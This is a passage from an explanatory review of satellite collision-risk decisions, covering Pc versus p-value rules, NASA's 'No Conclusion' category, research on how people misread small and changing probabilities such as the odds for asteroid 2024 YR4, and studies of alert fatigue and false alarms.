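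By the same lemma, Pc can be the better rule if the misses are distributed differently. If real passes are spread evenly across the encounter plane, as assumed in the standard formula for Pc, then Pc ranks conjunctions by their actual chance of collision, and no other rule can catch more collisions with the same number of maneuvers. The p-value's advantage appeared only when the misses had been moved toward the satellite, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real operations.

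An operator who wants to prevent the most collisions with a limited number of maneuvers has good reason to use the probability of collision (Pc), provided it is well calibrated. The p-value suits an operator who wants the same chance of detection in every conjunction and can carry out the maneuvers this requires. Morris and colleagues suggest that the known detection rate could justify those maneuvers for large constellations whose satellites maneuver automatically.

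### Whether to presume a collision or a miss

In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is the assumption kept unless the data give enough reason to reject it. Carpenter and colleagues use the null hypothesis that the objects will collide, so the operator moves unless the data exclude a collision. Elkantassi and Davison compare this to a proof by contradiction, in which the analyst assumes the unwanted conclusion and checks whether the data make it absurd. They argue that this approach suits a safety decision because it directly limits missed collisions.

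Hejduk and Snow defend the opposite presumption, which NASA's conjunction team uses. The team presumes a miss and recommends a maneuver only if there is good evidence of danger. Almost every close approach ends in a miss, and a maneuver carries risks of its own. If the orbit data are unreliable, the operator may also have no sound basis for choosing a maneuver or showing that the new path is safer. This last argument is strong when the data are so bad that nobody can say which direction is safer, but it doesn't apply to every diluted conjunction, because a large enough maneuver can still lower the risk when the covariance is wide but realistic.

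Hejduk and Snow's other main argument is that it is inconsistent to demand large maneuvers when there is a little information about an object and do nothing when there is none. Some debris is too small to track but large enough to disable a satellite. In a simulated catalog for low orbits, NASA's debris specialists counted about 300,000 objects at least 1 cm across, of which only about 25,000, or 8%, were being tracked. Operators accept the risk from the rest because they can do nothing about it.

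Untracked debris would endanger a satellite even if its operator avoided every tracked object, so the operator shouldn't expect these rules to make the satellite safe. A particular tracked conjunction may still be worth avoiding, depending on how much risk the maneuver removes and what its drawbacks are.

Hejduk and colleagues argue similarly that a better new radar reveals conjunctions that were always happening, so operators shouldn't have to maneuver whenever the new data are ambiguous. The radar doesn't change the total risk, but it gives the operator a chance to reduce it. Whether to take that chance again depends on the number of maneuvers per collision prevented.

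Hejduk has co-authored papers on both sides of this dispute. *Relevance of the American Statistical Society’s Warning on p-Values for Conjunction Assessment*, which he wrote with Carpenter, Alfano and others in 2017, framed the decision as a test of whether the objects will collide. He then argued for presuming a miss in 2019 and 2024, and in 2025 co-authored both the comparison of error curves and the study that counted 11,576 flagged events. The 2025 papers favor the p-value on statistical grounds but leave open whether operators can manage the false alarms. Hejduk and Snow say they would have no lasting objection to presuming a collision if the resulting number of maneuvers were acceptable. Much of the dispute is therefore about workload, which better tracking could reduce.

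### NASA's "No Conclusion" cell

Hejduk and colleagues sort conjunctions into four groups at the time of decision, assuming usable orbit data and stable space weather.

| Data | Pc above threshold | Pc below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough that Pc is not diluted | Risky | Safe |
| Poor enough that Pc is diluted | Risky | No Conclusion |

A high Pc calls for action even when the data are poor, because it has crossed the threshold despite dilution. But the operator can't tell from a low Pc that the conjunction is safe unless the data are good.

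The most useful practical lesson from the dispute is to separate what the operator knows from what the operator should do. If the deadline arrives, NASA's default is to leave the satellite where it is in both the "Safe" and "No Conclusion" cases. Before then, an operator can stop worrying about a safe conjunction unless an update changes that assessment, but should try to get more tracking data for an inconclusive one. A display with only "safe" and "risky" would hide this difference.

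Maximum Pc can help the operator decide which inconclusive cases deserve the effort. The most important are the few each year with a stated Pc below 1 in 10,000 but a maximum Pc above it. Hejduk and Snow call these cases critically diluted. In the higher band, where each satellite has about one such case a year, they suggest that operators could keep using ordinary Pc and handle these cases separately.

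At least one commercial service, Satcat, already does this. Its *Pc Dilution* describes how the service identifies conjunctions with high uncertainty and reports the maximum collision probability beside the ordinary value. An earlier version of the documentation advised operators to use the maximum as a fallback and to consider requesting more observations.

Operators can also set priorities by the damage a collision could cause. Hejduk and Snow estimated that a collision would produce at least 100 pieces of debris larger than 5 cm in about 70% of the critically diluted conjunctions in the higher band and 87% in the lower one. Extra tracking is most useful for these conjunctions. If the new data don't arrive in time, the potential harm to other satellites may justify a maneuver at a lower Pc than the operator would normally require.

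## How people misread small and changing probabilities

An operator with a fixed threshold can check whether a probability exceeds it without thinking about what either number means. But choosing the threshold, judging cases close to it and explaining the risk to managers all require understanding the probability. Most experiments on how people read probabilities have tested students or members of the public, so they show which mistakes are possible but not how often satellite operators make them.

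### Not knowing what the percentage refers to

A 30% chance of rain tomorrow means that when the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what they thought such a forecast meant. Each participant picked the best and worst of three explanations: that it would rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. They also explained the forecast in their own words.

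About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the correct explanation, which was about days. Only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and it was the explanation they most often picked as the worst of the three. They most often chose the explanation that it would rain 30% of the time. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and one woman in Berlin thought that 30 out of every 100 clouds would be black.

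Someone who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain for 30% of the time believes that rain is certain. That mistake could matter a great deal, but in this study it hardly affected what people said they would do. Those who understood the forecast said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, on average, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to the region.

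The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss a 1980 survey of 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students. Only 3% chose the explanation about time and 3% the one about area, but 56% thought the forecast gave the chance of rain somewhere in the area, when it actually gave the chance at any one point. The 1980 researchers concluded that people understood the percentage but not the event it referred to.

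Gigerenzer and colleagues think the main problem is a missing reference class, the set of cases that the percentage describes. They describe a psychiatrist who warned his patients that an antidepressant carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

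A collision probability also has a reference class, which is all conjunctions with the same probability. A manager might easily mistake a 1 in 20,000 risk from one conjunction for the satellite's risk over a whole year. If the satellite had 50 such conjunctions a year, its yearly risk would be about 1 in 400.

### Small probabilities that all look alike

People often can't tell how much worse one tiny probability is than another. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, ran experiments in which people read about the likelihood of serious accidents at a chemical plant. Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect* that, on average, people in their experiments would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. They also offered much the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

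Each participant saw only one of the probabilities. Most educated people know that 1 in 100,000 is a greater risk than 1 in a million, but either figure looks small on its own. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich information about the context to judge such small probabilities, and they tested comparisons with familiar risks such as fatal car accidents. Operators could have the same difficulty with conjunction messages, where the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 and SpaceX's threshold of 3 in 10 million could both look small even though they differ by a factor of more than 300.

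Seeing two probabilities together helps people rank them, but they may still underestimate the difference. In one study that Sunstein cites, each person valued two reductions in the risk of a serious injury, one three times as large as the other. They would pay only 20% more for the larger reduction (12 in 100,000) than for the smaller one (4 in 100,000).

Below a certain level, many people treat a risk as zero. In another study that Sunstein describes, the researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. Ninety percent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, the same risk adds up to about 1%. Sunstein thinks one person can often sensibly ignore a very small risk, but a regulator responsible for millions of people can't. The manager of a large fleet is in a similar position.

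In insurance experiments, many people offer nothing to cover an unlikely loss, while others offer far more than the loss would cost on average, so an average of their offers can hide both reactions. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found both groups in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*. They also found that when people had only vague information about the probability, making it 1,000 times higher had almost no effect on what they would pay. How worried people felt affected what they would pay much more than how likely they thought the loss was.

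A frightening description can make people even less sensitive to probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. They randomly assigned each student one of two probabilities and either a plain or a gruesome description of the cancer. The table shows the average offers at Harvard.

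| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

When the risk was described plainly, students offered about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. When it was described gruesomely, they offered only about 20% more. The groups were small, some with fewer than 20 students, so the exact amounts are unreliable. But an earlier experiment by other researchers found a similar pattern. People would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of a $20 fine, they would pay $1 and $18.

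Professionals can dismiss small risks too. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) reports that before the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, chemical firms considered such an accident too unlikely to worry about. This is a historical example, not an experiment, and it doesn't show whether the firms misunderstood the probability or estimated it badly.

### Learning about rare events from experience

People can give a rare event too much or too little weight, depending on how they learn about it. *Exaggerated Risk* explains that people tend to overweight small probabilities when researchers describe a gamble and state the probabilities. People who rely on their own experience may underweight a rare event, because they have probably never seen it happen.

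Arithmetic partly explains why people underestimate small risks they learn about from experience. Someone who faces a 1 in 20 risk 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the event, and could easily conclude that it doesn't happen. People who see it two or three times will overestimate the risk, but most will see it once or not at all, which makes the risk look about right or smaller than it is.

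Insurance records show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Sunstein reports that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then steadily declines. These records are weaker evidence than an experiment that controls what each person has seen, because income, prices and publicity may also affect who buys insurance.

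Satellite operators learn about collision risk both from the probability in each message and from their own experience. Because collisions are so rare, that experience consists almost entirely of misses. After years of misses, an operator might feel that 1 in 10,000 means never, even though such a record is consistent with the stated probability.

### Words such as "unlikely"

Forecasters often put a probability into words, and the same word can stand for very different numbers. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote a table from the website of the Dutch weather service, KNMI, that described a 10–30% chance of rain as "almost none" and a 70–90% chance as "a fair chance". The right word depends on the stakes as well as the number. A satellite operator would treat a 10% chance of collision as an emergency, since it is 1,000 times the common threshold.

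The KNMI table also had a column that translated 10–30% as "almost nowhere". Readers could easily conclude that the percentage meant how much of the area would get rain, which was one of the misreadings in the survey.

NASA's public updates on the asteroid 2024 YR4 show how loosely even specialists use words for small probabilities. *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), which collects several weeks of these updates, calls a 2.3% chance of hitting the Earth "an extremely low possibility" and later calls a 1.7% chance of hitting the Moon "a very small chance". Someone who saw only the words would probably have thought the Moon was more likely to be hit.

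Giving a number doesn't prevent misreading, because readers interpret it in their own words. In interviews for *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, people given estimates of 12% to 23% for their own risk of disease often considered the risk low and saw no reason to worry. Some thought their estimate was too high because they felt healthy. They may have misread the number, or they may have refused to believe it.

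### Taking a low number for evidence of safety

As with satellites, a low impact probability for an asteroid can reflect either good evidence of a miss or a lack of data. The history of asteroid 2024 YR4 includes both. A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid, which is about 60 meters across, on December 27, 2024. The table shows how the chance of an impact on December 22, 2032 changed as observations came in. The figures come from NASA; Borzych (2025), *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*; and Farnocchia (2025), *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a briefing by a NASA specialist.

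| Date of estimate | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | – |
| January 21, 2025 | About 0.5% | – |
| January 27 | 1% | – |
| February 18 | 3.1% | – |
| February 19 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| February 20 | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February | 0.004% | 1.7% |

The first estimate, 0.05%, was low mainly because the asteroid could have been almost anywhere in a huge region of space, and the Earth took up a tiny part of that region. The low estimate was therefore weak evidence of a miss, and the probability rose about 60-fold over the next seven weeks. The final estimate, 0.004%, was low because new observations had shrunk the region of possible positions and moved it away from the Earth.

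Anyone who took the first figure as proof of safety would have been right about the outcome, but for a bad reason. The same mistake could lead a satellite operator to stop requesting tracking data on a conjunction that needs it. The asteroid case illustrates how the mistake can arise, but not how common it is, because nobody tested how readers interpreted 0.05%.

### Taking a rising number for a growing danger

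The asteroid stayed on the same course between December and February, but its impact probability rose and then fell because the region of its possible positions shrank, at first with the Earth still inside it. The collision probability for a conjunction often rises and falls for the same reason.

People who watch a probability rise from 1.4% to 2.2% to 3.1% may wrongly expect it to keep rising. Lumley (2025), in *Low-flying rocks*, explains that if forecasters have judged their uncertainty correctly, tomorrow's probability will, on average, equal today's. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If the forecasters had good reason to expect a higher probability on average tomorrow, they should already have raised it today.

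A probability can still rise steadily for a long time under this rule. Suppose an impact probability is 1%, and each night's observations have a 90% chance of raising it by a ninth and a 10% chance of lowering it to zero. These changes average out to zero, but there is a 35% chance that the probability will rise ten nights in a row, to about 2.9%. A reader who sees only those ten nights would probably expect an impact, although the chance of one is still less than 3%.

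The rule also limits how often a small probability can become a large one. A calibrated probability of 1% has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20%. If it reached 20% more often than that, more than 1% of the cases that started at 1% would end in an impact, and the original figure would have been too low.

On February 4, two weeks before the impact probability peaked, Farnocchia used simulated observations to show other specialists how it might change. In the worst case he showed, it rose above 20%. He expected it to fall below 0.1%, but warned that a significant risk might remain when the asteroid became too faint to observe in April. Two days later, ESA told the public that the figure would probably rise before it fell.

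Paul Chodas, who heads NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, went further, saying that "no one should be concerned that the impact probability is rising", as quoted in Newser's *Nevermind on Those 2032 Asteroid Collision Odds*. He was right that the rise didn't mean the probability would keep rising. But a calibrated 3.1% is about three times as much reason for concern as a calibrated 1%, however the forecaster arrived at it. Earth stayed inside the shrinking region where the asteroid might pass, which was evidence for an impact, though far too little to make one likely. The specialists also acted on the rise. When the probability passed 1%, NASA sent the notifications its rules required, and an international warning network alerted other countries.

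Sources also disagree somewhat about whether the rise was normal. NASA and ESA called it expected, but Universe Today's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Was Earth's First Real-Life Defense Test* contrasts the asteroid with the 99.9% of newly discovered ones whose odds of impact did not rise with more data. Both descriptions can be roughly right. A calibrated probability of 0.05% has at most a 1.6% chance of ever reaching 3.1%, so such a climb was very unlikely in December. By late January the probability had reached 1%, and a further rise was no longer surprising.

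Press coverage grew along with the probability. Griffin recalls in *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids* that by February journalists regularly called 2024 YR4 a "city killer" or a potential apocalypse. Other reporters explained the rising odds well. Smithsonian Magazine's *Astronomers Raise Odds of Asteroid Impact in 2032 to 2.3 Percent* traced them from 1 in 63 to 1 in 53 to 1 in 43, but added that the steady climb was no reason to panic. Scientific American compared the asteroid to a bullet flying toward a paper target, with the Earth as the bull's-eye. We can't tell from these articles whether readers understood them.

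The chance of hitting the Moon followed the same course. It had reached about 4% by the time the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that astronomers observed the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 and ruled out an impact. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), the asteroid will pass the Moon at a distance of 22,900 km, give or take 800 km. The astronomers also ruled out any collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

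### Judging a forecast by what happened

On January 29, 2020, two dead satellites, the space telescope IRAS and the experimental satellite GGSE-4, passed each other about 900 km above Pittsburgh. C4ISRNET, a defense news site, reported that they were predicted to miss by no more than 18 meters. As details of the satellites' size, shape and paths emerged, estimates of the collision probability ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The satellites missed, and neither could have maneuvered to avoid a collision.

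The miss was only weak evidence that the warning had been wrong or that 1 in 20 had been an exaggeration, though it would be easy to conclude either. A miss was 95% likely if the true chance of a collision was 1 in 20, and 99.9% likely if it was 1 in 1,000. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible beforehand should therefore have become only about 51% confident in the lower one. It would take about 60 such passes without a collision to favor the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

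Checking how the analysts made the two estimates is a better way to judge them. For example, an analyst who overlooks a long boom will understate the combined radius and can get a figure many times too low. The error is equally serious whether or not the objects collide.

People can misread the asteroid forecast in the same way. Farnocchia notes that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once in 5,000 years. He reasons that if astronomers see every such impact coming and their warnings are calibrated, there will be 100 warnings of 1% for each impact, or about one every 50 years. Ninety-nine of those 100 warnings will look like mistakes to anyone who judges them by the outcome. The fall to 0.004% in 2025 therefore doesn't show that the 3.1% forecast was wrong.

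People can also make this mistake in the opposite direction. Sunstein argues that after a disaster, jurors and officials are unlikely to care much that it had seemed improbable, because what matters to them is that it happened. If an operator left a satellite in place at a collision probability of 1 in 20,000 and it was then hit, an investigator might well call the decision reckless. To judge it fairly, the investigator would have to ask what the operator knew at the time, including how good the tracking was, and whether the threshold was sensible. Sunstein does not test the claim about jurors and officials with an experiment that varies the outcome and keeps the decision the same.

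### Whether training and expertise help

Exposure to probabilities often teaches people little about what they mean. Gigerenzer and colleagues compared each person's understanding of a rain forecast with the share of their life in which the local media had published rain probabilities. People with more exposure were slightly more likely to understand the forecast, with a correlation of 0.2. New Yorkers, who had seen such forecasts since 1965, did best, but across the five cities longer exposure did not reliably go with better understanding. Professionals were often confused too. Robert Mureau of KNMI told the researchers that when his institute asked people, including meteorologists, about the forecasts, the confusion was "striking".

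Direct help with the figures seems to work better. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* describes six experiments in which some people judged an outcome less likely when they saw a separate probability for each way it could happen than when they saw only the total. A small share of participants who gave very low answers caused at least part of the effect, and it shrank when the researchers helped people understand the figures. A fleet manager who sees five conjunctions, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, could similarly underestimate the total risk of about 5 in 10,000.

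Some misreadings may also do less harm in practice than surveys suggest. LeClerc's doctoral thesis in psychology, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites a small body of research in which non-experts made good use of probabilities in weather forecasts. People may make better decisions when told there is a 30% chance of rain, even if they can't explain exactly what the figure means.

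There is less evidence on specialists. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, cites a study in which building owners considered earthquake protection less important than engineers did. The engineers may have understood the risk better, but the owners also had to pay for the work. The asteroid specialists correctly said that the probability would probably rise and then fall. They had seen this happen with the asteroid Apophis in 2004, and they could simulate what might happen next. This single case suggests that experience of how a forecast usually changes can prevent people from misreading a trend.

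Satellite operators have specialist training too, but that may not protect them from every mistake. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that operators were surprised to learn how often a real collision could stay below their threshold, though this is an impression rather than a measured result. *Human Factors for Space Operators*, by Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues, discusses fatigue, shift work and safety culture, drawing mostly on aviation research. It describes no test of how operators interpret a collision probability (Pc).

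The earlier exercise, in which six analysts judged the same 30 conjunctions, comes closer, but all six saw the same information, and the researchers did not test how the analysts interpreted the probability. A controlled study would randomly assign operators to groups, show each group the same conjunctions with different information beside the probability, and compare the groups' understanding and decisions.

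## Why people stop responding to frequent warnings

Suppose an operator moves a satellite whenever the collision probability reaches 1 in 10,000, and a warning arrives with exactly that probability. If the probability is calibrated, the satellite would pass safely 9,999 times in 10,000 without the maneuver. Almost every warning the operator acts on will therefore be a false alarm, even though the threshold is sensible and nobody has made a mistake.

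An operator who ignored the warnings would also seem to be right most of the time. If warnings above the threshold have an average collision probability of 1 in 2,000, and one arrives every month for 30 years, an operator who ignored all 360 would have an 84% chance of never seeing a collision. If the operator set the threshold where the expected loss from a collision equals the cost of a maneuver, ignoring a warning has, on average, an expected cost five times that of the maneuver, but nobody sees that cost until a collision happens.

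False alarms outnumber true ones in many other fields too. Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings. For example, a detector might catch 99% of dangerous cases and wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones. If 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, it will give 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones over 100,000 cases.

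Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings, caused by the number of warnings or by past false alarms. People may lose trust in the warnings, respond to only as many as they expect to be true, or receive too many to consider properly. They may also overlook dangerous cases because such cases are rare, even without any false alarms.

### Losing trust in an alarm

Psychologists call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. They also distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work when it is silent. People who comply too little ignore true alarms, and those who rely too much on the alarm relax even when it has failed to detect a problem.

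In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested how false alarms and misses affect compliance and reliance. They asked 32 students to track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range, and the students had to press a key as quickly as possible.

One group had no help. The others had a voice alert that was either perfect, gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 harmless trials, or missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect. In the table, accuracy is a standard score for telling failures from harmless trials, and higher is better.

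| Alarm | Response time after a true alarm (seconds) | Response time for all failures (seconds) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 | 0.88 | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm often went off falsely took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with a perfect alarm. They were also slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. They still responded to 93% of the true alarms, but to only 35% of the false ones. Dixon and colleagues think they were slow because they checked the gauge before responding. This was reasonable, since 32 of the 72 alarms they heard were false.

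Students whose alarm often missed failures responded quickly when it did sound. They also caught 95% of the failures it missed, because they kept watching the gauge.

False alarms also affected what students did when the alarm was silent. The alarm that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely ignore the gauge when it was silent. Yet they tracked the target worse during silent periods than students with a perfect alarm, probably because they were still checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may come to distrust an alarm altogether. The alarm with many false alarms also sounded nine times as often as the one with many misses, so the interruptions may have caused some of the harm. Each group had only about eight students, and failures in the experiment were far more common than satellite collisions are.

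Satellite operators could easily make the opposite mistake and relax because they have received no serious warning. The earlier calculation of the probability of detection (Pd) showed that poor tracking can keep even a direct hit below the threshold. Operators notice the frequent false alarms, but a warning system can miss dangerous conjunctions for years before one ends in a collision. So even operators who have learned from experience to distrust warnings have almost no reason to doubt the system when it doesn't issue one.

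### Responding to only some of the alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

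Matching, or responding to alarms only as often as they prove true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true and a person responds to a quarter of them at random, they will miss three-quarters of the real events and still waste effort on a quarter of the false alarms. They should respond every time if a missed event is much worse than an unnecessary response, and may do better to ignore the alarms if an unnecessary response is worse. A satellite operator who matched a calibrated probability of 1 in 10,000 would act on one warning in 10,000, and would almost certainly choose the wrong one.

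Responding to only some alarms makes sense when people have information that helps them choose which ones. A conjunction message gives operators a separate probability for each event and details of the tracking behind it. An operator who sees only a red light for every conjunction above the threshold has much less information for making that choice.

### Receiving too many warnings

Doctors and nurses receive many automatic alerts, and records show how they responded to each one. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about care such as vaccines and cancer screening, plus about 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The clinicians accepted about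 a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit were less likely to accept each one. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder, for example 14% instead of 20%. It was a further 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference, so being busy doesn't seem to explain the results.

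Ancker and colleagues also checked whether clinicians became used to new reminders over time. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only one had acceptance that peaked early and then fell. It was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. This is weak evidence against a gradual loss of response, because six reminders is a small sample and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of others. In an earlier study they cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

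The study also can't prove that extra reminders caused clinicians to accept fewer. The clinicians it compared had different patients, and some clinicians may have received more reminders that didn't suit the patient. Other research on alert volume is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. But they cite a randomized trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

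Timing and relevance may matter as much as volume. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. One doctor wanted an additional alert when all of a patient's blood test results had come back.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In some cases, hospital staff deliberately disabled alarms or avoided using them because they had found them so exhausting before.

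### Missing rare events

People often miss things they rarely see, even when they are looking for them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It is a serious concern in medical screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it has been found in radiologists and airport screeners, and that many attempts to reduce it have had little success.

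People may miss rare targets for several reasons. When they rarely find a target, they become more willing to answer that there isn't one. Eye-tracking studies show that they often fail to look directly at rare targets, and sometimes look straight at one and still reject it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested whether lapses of attention could explain the misses. Sixty people each made 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the searches. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else.

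In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. This finding depends on people reporting their thoughts accurately, and even the rarer targets were far more common than satellite collisions. But the result suggests that boredom can be a problem in itself, which more reliable alarms wouldn't necessarily solve.

The low-prevalence effect probably matters less when software compares each collision probability with a threshold, because the operator doesn't have to find the dangerous cases by eye. It could matter more for an analyst who checks hundreds of messages for an unrealistic covariance or a badly diluted probability. Most of those messages would have neither problem, so the analyst could easily miss a message that had one.

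### When people keep responding despite false alarms

In air traffic control, an automatic conflict alert warns the controller that two aircraft may come too close to each other. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not come too close to each other more often.

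The controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were already watching the aircraft and could judge the danger for themselves. A satellite operator usually can't, because the conjunction message and the tracking data behind it are often the only evidence of an approaching object.

The result may also not hold where nearly every alert is false. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African air traffic system over 11 months and classified 313 of them as false. Wickens and colleagues compared only five facilities, and their overall false-alert rate was far lower.

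About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and studies disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings (the cry-wolf effect). *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that a county's actual false-alarm rate helped predict whether people took protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such relationship in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States.

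In both studies, people's impressions of the local false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. This makes Trainor and colleagues' result harder to explain, because people can't consciously respond to a rate they don't know. They may have learned from experience without being able to estimate the rate, or counties with many false alarms may have differed in other ways.

Differences between the studies may explain some of the disagreement. Trainor and colleagues surveyed people across the country within a month of a warning. Lim and colleagues studied a region where false alarms were so common that for about 30% of participants, every tornado warning in their county over the previous five years had been false. They also found, unexpectedly, that people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. People who pay close attention to the weather might notice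 more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously, but the surveys can't show whether this explains the result.

Lim and colleagues cite an analysis by Simmons and Sutter, who found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates, after allowing for factors such as tornado strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. However, casualty records don't show whether the people who died had heard a warning and ignored it.

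### Whether fewer false alarms would help

Raising the threshold for giving a warning reduces false alarms but also misses more real events. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this approach with students who played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

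A computer also advised most of the students to salt above a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. The table shows what would happen to someone who followed the advice on all 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing.

| Threshold for advice to salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
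| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The best advice was wrong on 64% of the nights when it recommended salting. Raising the threshold for recommending salting to 40% reduced this only to 53%, and the advice then missed nine more freezing nights and cost $15,000 more. Students rated the advice as slightly more trustworthy when it gave fewer false alarms. But at the 40% threshold, their decisions matched the advice no better than those of students who hadn't seen it.

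LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that a slightly lower false-alarm rate didn't significantly improve either compliance or the quality of decisions. Adding the chance of freezing to the forecast improved both. The average expected cost of students' decisions was $1,084 a night with only a temperature forecast, $1,052 with advice as well, and $1,002 with both advice and a probability. The probability may have helped because students could see that a night with a 25% chance of freezing would usually stay above freezing. It also let them see which recommendations were borderline.

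The participants were students playing for small prizes, and each saw many freezing nights in a short time. A satellite operator may never see a collision, so adding a probability is less certain to protect an operator's trust in the same way.

### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

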